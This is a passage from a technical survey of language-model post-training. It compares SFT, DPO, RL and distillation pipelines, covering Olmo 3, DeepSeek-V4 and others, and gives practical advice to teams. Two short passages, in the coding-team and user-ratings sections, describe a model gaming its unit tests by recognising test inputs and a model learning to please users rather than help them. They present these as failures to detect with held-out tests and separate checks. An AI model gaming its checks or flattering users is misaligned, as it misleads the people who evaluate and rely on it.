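| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Six specialists trained with RL, SFT on their responses, GRPO on mixed tasks |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi, January 2026) | SFT, about six specialists, on-policy distillation |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai, February 2026) | SFT, then RL for reasoning, for agent tasks and for general use |
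| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia, June 2026) | SFT, then two rounds of on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft, June 2026) | Three specialists trained with RL, SFT on their reasoning, RL |

Llama 3 had no RL stage, but the model generated new responses in every round, so its post-training was a form of iterative DPO. R1 changed the purpose of SFT by using a first stage mainly to give RL a usable starting point and a second to refine what the model had learned from RL.

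Training pipelines have moved to specialists partly because, when a single RL run mixes mathematics, programming and agent tasks, improving the model on one eventually makes it worse on another. Separate teams can also train different specialists at the same time.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data, code and saved models from every stage, so their pipeline is unusually easy to examine. Their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, went through the same three stages as Tülu 3:

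1. **SFT** on about 2.25 million examples. Other developers' reasoning models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the responses. Programs had to pass test cases, and responses to prompts with precise instructions had to satisfy a verifier.
2. **DPO** on 200,000 pairs. Following the delta learning approach, Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen response and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B every rejected one, so the pairs needed no judge.
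3. **RL** on about 105,000 prompts, using a version of GRPO with no KL penalty. Verifiers scored mathematics, programming and precise instructions, and Qwen3 32B scored general chat.

After the first release, the team continued the RL run from 750 steps to 2,300 and called the result Olmo 3.1 Think.

| Test | SFT | DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
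| LiveCodeBench, programming | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench, precise instructions | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2, chat | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

DPO produced the largest gains in programming and chat, and RL produced the largest gain in following precise instructions. Part of the RL gain reflects direct practice, because the RL prompts included constraints from a training set built for IFBench. The longer RL run also lowered the chat score to where it was after SFT, before DPO raised it. The rise in safety is harder to explain because the RL data had no safety category.

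These scores show what each stage added in one fixed order. To find out whether DPO was needed at all, Ettinger and colleagues ran RL on a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it:

| Average over ten benchmarks | No RL | 1,000 steps of RL |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

The full sequence had the highest average. Ettinger and colleagues also write that RL brings greater improvements after DPO than directly after SFT, but by these averages it added 1.4 points after DPO and 1.8 after SFT. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference may be noise. The table supports starting RL from a DPO model rather than an SFT model, but it doesn't show that DPO makes RL itself more effective.

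A second test shows why they did not simply add more SFT. An early 7B version averaged 70.3. Fine-tuning it on the chosen responses alone lowered that average to 64.5, while DPO on the same responses, paired with the weaker model's, raised it to 72.9. They think the model had already learned from better examples, so imitating these responses no longer helped.

For the 32B model, RL used far more compute than DPO. A DPO run used 64 GPUs for at most 18 hours, or about 1,150 GPU-hours. The first RL run took about five days on 224 GPUs, roughly 27,000 GPU-hours, and the extension took another 113,000 GPU-hours. Of the 28 machines in the RL run, 20 generated responses and eight trained the policy.

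However, those figures leave out the compute used to produce the offline data. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which measured the energy used to develop the Olmo 3 family, generating synthetic data took about 4.9 million GPU-hours. That is 35 times as many as both RL runs together, though the work used an older kind of chip and covered several models. The total includes the SFT and DPO data and the trial answers used to discard RL prompts that were too easy. Other teams can now download the data, so they can repeat the offline stages with far less compute than the Allen Institute used.

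The same project trained two variants in different ways. Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, starts from the reasoning model's SFT version because this improved its mathematics and programming without making its answers longer. It was then trained on about 2.2 million SFT examples and 260,000 preference pairs, some of them judged by a GPT model (*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026). The RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO and apply RL directly to the pretrained model. The team built them mainly to let researchers study how pretraining data affects RL.

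### Why many builders dropped DPO

After R1, DPO disappeared from most leading training recipes. In Interconnects, Lambert suggests that DPO helps Olmo because Olmo's SFT data came from other companies' models and differs a good deal from what Olmo itself would write. SFT on such data leaves flaws that DPO can correct. A laboratory that generates SFT data with its own earlier models has fewer such flaws to correct. Timbers adds that builders still use preferences, now as part of the reward in RL.

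Lambert presents this as a hypothesis, and Timbers suspects fashion also played a part. He points to Nemotron 3 Super, a smaller Nvidia model that kept a traditional RLHF stage after several rounds of RL with verifiers and gained a lot from it.

### How DeepSeek-V4 merges its specialists

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline that trains each specialist model with SFT and then GRPO on its own domain. Some specialists also reason for longer than others, because the strength of the RL stage's length penalty varies by reasoning mode.

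For tasks that a program can check, DeepSeek uses rules and test cases to compute the reward. For other tasks, it replaced the usual reward model with the policy itself, which grades responses against rubrics. RL trains the policy to grade as well as to answer, so it can use its own reasoning when grading, and the method needs only a small set of human annotations. The online stage therefore includes a self-improvement method, and only the rubrics and annotations keep the judge from drifting as the policy changes.

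More than ten specialists then teach a single student by on-policy distillation, which minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. On a mathematics problem, the student should learn mainly from the mathematics specialist. In V3.2, a final round of GRPO on mixed tasks did this job. DeepSeek replaced it because mixed RL, like averaging the specialists' parameters, often makes the merged model worse than the specialists.

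DeepSeek found that scoring only the tokens the student generated gave noisy updates and often made training unstable, so it trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Storing all those probabilities would take too much space, so the system stores each teacher's final hidden states and recomputes the probabilities from them when needed.

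Nvidia found that specialist teachers gave poor guidance when their training differed too much from the student's, probably because the student's responses were unlike anything the teachers would generate. The problem arose because its teams developed the teachers and the student in parallel. Timbers also notes that it is unclear how much better on-policy distillation is than plain SFT on the specialists' responses, the method Microsoft used.

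Moonshot AI changed how it trains its Kimi models within about a year. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with a trillion parameters that was trained on a large set of synthetic agent tasks and then in one joint RL stage. K2.5 also combined SFT with joint RL. For K3, which Kimi announced as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the company switched to training specialists. *Kimi K3*, an independent set of research notes, lists SFT, nine specialists for different domains and levels of reasoning effort, and on-policy distillation from all of them.

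### Different orders in smaller models

Two reports from autumn 2026 describe smaller models whose training combines the same methods in other ways. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model designed to run on a user's own device. The model first trains for about one epoch (one pass through the data) on human-written and synthetic examples. Next comes on-policy distillation, in which a teacher guides the model token by token. RL comes last, with reward models, verifiers and task success as the signals. DeepSeek-V4 needs RL before distillation because RL creates its teachers, but a small model that already has a capable teacher can copy the teacher's ability before RL.

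*Limite 1B* (2026) keeps DPO. The model first learns from a teacher, then goes through one epoch of offline DPO with length-normalised log-ratios, and then alternates between RL and SFT. With a high learning rate and responses from older versions of the policy, long RL runs eventually became unstable. Short SFT stages between RL runs added specific information and raised the chance that at least one of several attempts was right, but they could also pull the model away from its own style of response and make individual answers less coherent. The developers averaged the parameters of several saved versions of the model before the last RL run.

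Adding a stage can also do harm. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base after different sequences of SFT, GRPO and self-distillation, in which a copy of the model serves as the teacher. Averaged over four sets of competition problems, accuracy was as follows:

| Stages | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1% |
| SFT | 11.5% |
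| SFT, GRPO | 11.9% |
| SFT, GRPO, self-distillation | 4.7% |
| SFT, self-distillation | 1.6% |

Self-distillation directly after SFT lengthened the typical response from about 21,000 tokens to 36,000 and left hardly any responses in the required format. Running GRPO before self-distillation limited this damage but did not prevent it. GRPO and self-distillation each ran for only 100 steps, so the small gain from GRPO is weak evidence of what a full RL stage would achieve.

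### Why offline training usually comes first

RL can strengthen only what the policy already does at least occasionally. SFT on another model's solutions can make correct reasoning common enough for RL to find. Zhao and colleagues describe this SFT as widening the range of behaviour a model can reach, and RL as then improving behaviour within that range. Distillation at the end transfers the gains from earlier stages to the final model. A strong pretrained model can sometimes skip the initial SFT. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with RL alone, but then used that model's reasoning to prepare the full R1 pipeline, which begins with SFT.

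Cost is another reason to run DPO before RL. A team can try several learning rates for DPO in a day, as the Allen Institute did, but may be able to afford only one long RL run, so it makes sense to start that run from the best model available.

Offline data also suits the early stages of training because it goes out of date as the policy changes. R1 and Limite 1B both return to SFT after RL, but R1 avoids much of this problem by using responses the model wrote after RL had improved it.

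### What builders leave out of their reports

Even the most open developers test only a few of the possible pipelines. Ettinger and colleagues say they could not compare every dataset and algorithm because RL experiments were too long and expensive. They tested new algorithms mainly on mathematics, chose the data mixture using the 7B model, and reused it for the 32B model without repeating the comparisons.

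The gain from a stage also depends on the stages around it. The slides *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) describe two SFT models from the development of such a pipeline. The one that scored lower after SFT scored much higher than the other after DPO. A team that kept only the highest-scoring model at each stage would have discarded it. Readers cannot detect this kind of mistake in reports that give only the chosen pipeline's scores.

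Training reports sometimes give opposite advice. Timbers notes that the Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 reports both recommend changing the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the responses are, over the course of RL. However, one recommends lowering it and the other recommends raising it. Both could be right for their own data and models, but copying either recommendation into another pipeline is risky.

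Developers sometimes choose a recipe partly for reasons unrelated to how well it trains a model. Lambert says the Allen Institute kept three simple stages partly because it had too few people to run many specialist projects at once, and that technical reports seldom discuss such limits. He also warns that two pipelines may be more alike in practice than their reports suggest, because each company chooses what to emphasise.

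A finished model's high benchmark score is weak evidence that any one training stage helped. Franzen (2026), in *'Better than DeepSeek'*, reported that MiMo-V2.6-Pro had the highest score of any open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. MiMo-V2.6-Pro is from the same family as the model that introduced distillation from many specialists, but its score also depends on its pretraining, data and size. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclose much less about how they train their leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether those models follow the published recipes.

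## How should a team choose, given its data and hardware?

The choice depends mainly on what can score the model's responses and how reliable the scores are. A team can test this with a few hundred prompts before training.

A team may not need to train a model. Lambert, in *Q&A 3*, says the choice between training on a company's own examples and putting them in the prompt depends on cost, usage and the value of the improvement. He advises building evaluations first and assumes that a meaningful training effort costs at least millions. Trials are much cheaper. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, completed about 240 training runs on models of up to 7 billion parameters for roughly \$705 of GPU time.

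### Six questions, in order

| Question | If yes | If no | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a program check the answers? | Online, with a verifier | Look for preference data | Strong for mathematics and code |
| Are there preference pairs close to the model's own writing? | Offline DPO | Compare their quality with the model's own responses | Moderate, varies by model and task |
| Is there hardware to generate responses during training? | Online or semi-online | One new batch, then offline | Moderate |
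| Is the reward model or judge reliable on this model's outputs? | Online | Offline, with recorded judgements | Moderate |
| Does the model judge better than it produces? | Self-improvement, for a round or two | Find an outside signal | Good for mathematics, weak elsewhere |
| Has someone inspected the data? | Train | Inspect it first | Strong for DPO |

Online training is more attractive when a program can check answers, because the program can score any number of new responses at almost no cost. But the advantage may not extend beyond the trained task. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, and it solved 58.0% of new school problems when trained with a form of GRPO and 49.1% when trained with DPO. On harder competition problems, the scores of the five methods tested were within 0.54 points of one another.

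Offline DPO suits a team that already has preference pairs, if those pairs resemble what the model writes. For a weak model, the quality of the pairs can matter more than the resemblance. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports that a Mistral model with only SFT learned more from pairs written by the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than from its own, while the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B learned more from their own.

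The better source of responses also depends on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the same loss and number of pairs, and varied only the source of the responses. Training on the model's own responses rather than those of other models led to win rates 5.7 points higher on mathematics and 7.0 higher on coding, but 2.9 lower on creative writing and 3.3 lower on recommendations. Each category is only a small part of the benchmark, so the smaller differences may be noise. Across two models and two datasets, an even mixture of the two sources beat the better single source by 1.5 to 5.9 points, so old pairs are often worth keeping.

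With adapters, even GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter model can fit on one 80 GB GPU, so a team with little hardware is limited mainly by time. In mathematics, semi-online training with new responses every 100 updates worked about as well as fully online training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise that takes less compute, in which the team generates one batch of the model's own responses before training and mixes it with existing data.

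Without a verifier, online training needs a judge that is reliable on the outputs of the model being trained. Public rankings are a poor guide to that. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), the benchmark scores of 113 reward models correlated strongly (0.87) with their performance at picking the best of 16 responses. But in PPO runs with 17 reward models, scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about equally good policies. High-scoring reward models often failed if they came from a different base model than the policy, and performance also dropped if they had been trained on different prompts. *RewardBench 2* therefore recommends copying a good reward model's recipe instead of using the finished model. If no judge is reliable, offline training is safer because the policy cannot keep adapting to the judge's mistakes.

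Self-judgement comes later in the order because its errors are harder to detect, especially on open-ended tasks with no known answers to check against.

Inspecting the data matters for every method that uses recorded responses. DPO can exaggerate a small, consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses. In one case, training a model to prefer three headings to two led it to write more than 80. A team should compare the chosen and rejected responses for length, formatting and refusals, and read a sample of pairs. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) goes further, annotating five popular preference datasets sample by sample. Comparing the text will still miss some harmful pairs. Razin and colleagues found that the similarity of the model's internal vectors for the two responses predicted which pairs would make the chosen one less likely, but the number of edits separating the responses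 did not.

### Tests to run before training

No study has established pass marks that hold for every model, so these tests rely on comparisons.

The first test measures how close old data is to the model's writing. The team computes the model's average log-probability per token on the dataset's responses, then on new responses the model writes to the same prompts. If the model's own responses average −0.4 (a typical token probability of 0.67) and the dataset's responses average −1.6 (0.20), the dataset is far from what the model would write.

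*P$^2$-DPO* (2026), a paper on models that read images, argues that DPO's updates vanish on such responses. At the start of training, every pair has the same weight, so the updates don't vanish then, but they can shrink quickly. If training raises a short answer's probability from $10^{-24}$ to $10^{-9}$, its log-ratio reaches 34.5. At $\beta = 0.1$, this alone cuts the pair's weight by 94%, although the model still almost never gives that answer.

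Low likelihood alone does not rule out a dataset's responses, since a weak model may need responses unlike its own. Sun and colleagues' source comparison can help a team choose. It uses a preference model to pick between the policy's responses and the dataset's, and needs only two responses from each source per prompt. In tests on two further models, the policy's own responses won 35% of comparisons for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 22% for Pythia 6.9B, and the dataset was the better source for both, as these win rates suggested. But a first round of training on either source made Pythia worse, so the comparison can't show whether training will help at all.

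A team can test a reward model by having people label about 300 pairs of the policy's outputs. If the reward model agrees with 70% of the labels, the margin of error is about five points. It is useful to compare that agreement rate with how often the labellers agree with one another. Some pairs should include the responses that the reward model scores highest, because training will make those more common.

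The scores also need enough spread. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to all the responses a policy is likely to write. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

$$\big(\text{average variance of the rewards}\big)^{-1/3}$$

A variance 1,000 times smaller therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. A perfectly accurate reward model can lead to slower progress than a less accurate one, and how well a reward model separates responses can depend on which policy wrote them. To compare reward models, a team can put them on the same scale and then measure the spread of each model's scores across eight responses to each prompt.

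To check a verifier, someone should read about 200 of the answers it accepted. If all of them are right, the true share of wrong acceptances is probably below 1.5%. Someone should also read rejected answers, because some may be correct but wrongly formatted. Li tested a 3-billion-parameter model that scored 62.9% when the verifier searched flexibly for its answer, but 10.7% when the verifier required an exact format. SFT halved that gap, so a team with this problem may not need RL to fix it.

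The last test measures how well the model judges its own responses. The model writes eight responses to each of 300 prompts with known answers, grades them, and picks the best one for each prompt. If 60% of all the responses are right and 68% of the picked ones are, the gain is eight percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly five. The team should also try picking the longest response each time, because if that works as well, the model's judgement adds nothing.

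### One 80 GB GPU and 20,000 old preference pairs

If a team has an instruction-tuned model with 8 billion parameters and preference pairs generated by other models, it should remove mislabelled and near-identical pairs, then use ordinary DPO with adapters.

If the source comparison favours the model's own responses, the team should replace half of the old pairs with new ones, labelled by a reward model that has passed the tests. Four 500-token responses to each of 10,000 prompts total 20 million tokens. An H100 that generates 64 responses at once, at 5 milliseconds per step, would need at least 26 minutes to generate them.

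The fallback is SFT on the chosen responses, but only if a judge prefers them to what the model already writes. Otherwise SFT can make the model worse, as it did in the Olmo 3 tests.

DPO often works even when the probability of the chosen responses falls, so this fall does not prove that training is failing. A clearer sign of failure is that people start to prefer the original model's responses to new prompts while the training loss keeps falling.

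### A coding team with unit tests and several GPU nodes

This team should use GRPO with the unit tests as the verifier, provided the model already solves some of the problems. If it solves a problem 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight programs will contain no passing program and provide no training signal. In that case, the team should start with easier problems or with SFT on good solutions. The team can use some nodes to generate programs while others train the policy.

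If GRPO is unstable or too expensive, the team can have the model write several programs for each problem, pair a passing program with a failing one, and train on the pairs with DPO. It should generate new programs for each round, because DPO failed completely in Xu and colleagues' test when it used the programs that came with the dataset.

The team should keep some tests out of training. If the pass rate rises on the training tests but not on the hidden ones, the model is probably exploiting gaps in the tests. Programs that recognise particular test inputs are direct evidence of this.

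### A specialist field with written principles and few labels

A team working on pension law, for example, might have 20 pages of principles and enough expert time for 300 comparisons, or 25 hours at five minutes each. Those comparisons are better used to test a judge than to train one, because training took about 2,000 comparisons or more in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

The team can turn the principles into rubrics and have the model write 16 responses to each prompt with the principles in its context. It can then follow SIGMA's approach and run SFT on the response that the judge rates highest. To limit the biases that Song describes, the team should use a judge from another model family, control for length and compare responses in both orders. The model should judge its own responses only if it passes the self-judgement test on expert-labelled questions.

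As a fallback, the team can put the principles and a few worked examples in the prompt without training the model. If the model lacks specialist knowledge, the team should also supply documents, because filtering the model's own responses cannot add facts.

Training is failing if rubric scores rise but experts who compare responses without the rubric prefer the original model. The evidence for this approach is weaker than for coding because SIGMA's tests measured general conduct, not specialist advice.

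### A stream of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings

These thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings suit KTO, which learns from single responses. Users rarely leave equal numbers of each, so the weights need adjusting. Ethayarajh and colleagues in effect recommend giving the good ratings 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With 18,000 thumbs-up and 2,000 thumbs-down ratings, each thumbs-down should therefore count 6 to 9 times as much as each thumbs-up.

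The tests that favoured KTO over DPO used ratings derived from existing preference data, so they are only indirect evidence about a live product. Only a minority of real users leave ratings, and a thumbs-down doesn't show why the user disliked the response. Song describes RLBFF, a method that ties each yes-or-no label to one criterion, such as correctness or clarity. A product could collect similar information by asking users for the reason behind a low rating.

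The fallback is DPO, which trains on preference pairs. For each response that received a thumbs-down, the model writes a new one to the same prompt. If a tested judge prefers the new response, the two responses become a preference pair.

If both good and bad responses become less likely during training, the learning rate may be too high. If the share of thumbs-up ratings rises while accuracy falls in a separate check, the model may be learning to please users instead of helping them, which is more serious.

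### How published advice compares

Song recommends a method for each of several situations. The evidence supports using existing data when a team lacks the resources to generate new responses, and using GRPO with verifiers for mathematics and code, but other recommendations need correcting. Song lists DPO among the methods that save memory by dropping the reference model, but DPO uses one. With adapters, the reference model takes no extra memory, so memory is rarely a reason to prefer SimPO or ORPO over DPO.

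For a new field with no preference data, Song recommends iterative DPO and self-play methods such as SPIN. However, SPIN needs a demonstration for every prompt, which a new field may not have. Song also warns that online training can amplify the errors of a weak starting model, which is common in a new field. Song considers checking each step necessary for complex reasoning, but Olmo 3 improved at competition mathematics without a step-by-step judge.

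Li advises testing methods at the model size the team will deploy, and the results support this. SimPO scored lowest of five methods at 1.5 billion parameters (38.7%) and highest at 7 billion (85.8%). The advice to prefer SimPO at 7 billion has weaker support, because it beat DPO by only two points on 1,319 problems.

Li also recommends ordinary DPO because none of its 19 variants was significantly better. That is a sensible default, but the variants may not be equal. ORPO led by 4.1 points and DPO-Positive by 3.9, and five runs of each were too few to rule out chance after correcting for so many comparisons. The advice to use SFT on small models is weakened by the fact that SFT and DPO had different information in these experiments. SFT learned from correct solutions, while DPO learned from pairs of the model's own responses.

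*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends DPO for accumulated feedback and PPO when the model needs to explore. This advice leaves out online DPO, which often performs as well as RL. The guide's example is a medical system that records a patient's state, a recommendation and a safety verdict. DPO needs preference pairs, but each of these records has only one recommendation and one verdict, so KTO suits them better unless the system also stores an alternative.

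### The case for the simplest method

A team should start with the simplest method that passes the tests, partly because its failures are easier to diagnose. If SFT makes a model worse, the examples or the learning rate are probably at fault. With GRPO and a reward model, the cause could also be the reward model, the choice of prompts or the software that generates responses. Better data also often helps more than a more complex algorithm, as Ivison and colleagues found when they compared datasets.

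Software support also favours SFT, DPO, GRPO and RLOO. In its TRL library, Hugging Face marks the trainers for PPO, online DPO, KTO and ORPO as experimental, but not the trainers for these four methods.

Lambert calls SFT the foundation and says great models can still come mostly from it, although SFT, unlike RL, cannot teach a model from its own mistakes.

A team that starts simply risks stopping too early, especially if it relies on one noisy comparison. Repeated runs help only if they differ. Li found that many runs with supposedly different random seeds were identical because the software put the data in the same order every time.

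A team should move to a more complex method when evaluation reveals a fault that the current method cannot correct, such as an error that appears in none of the existing preference pairs. The team then needs new responses from the model and a judge that reliably penalises the error.
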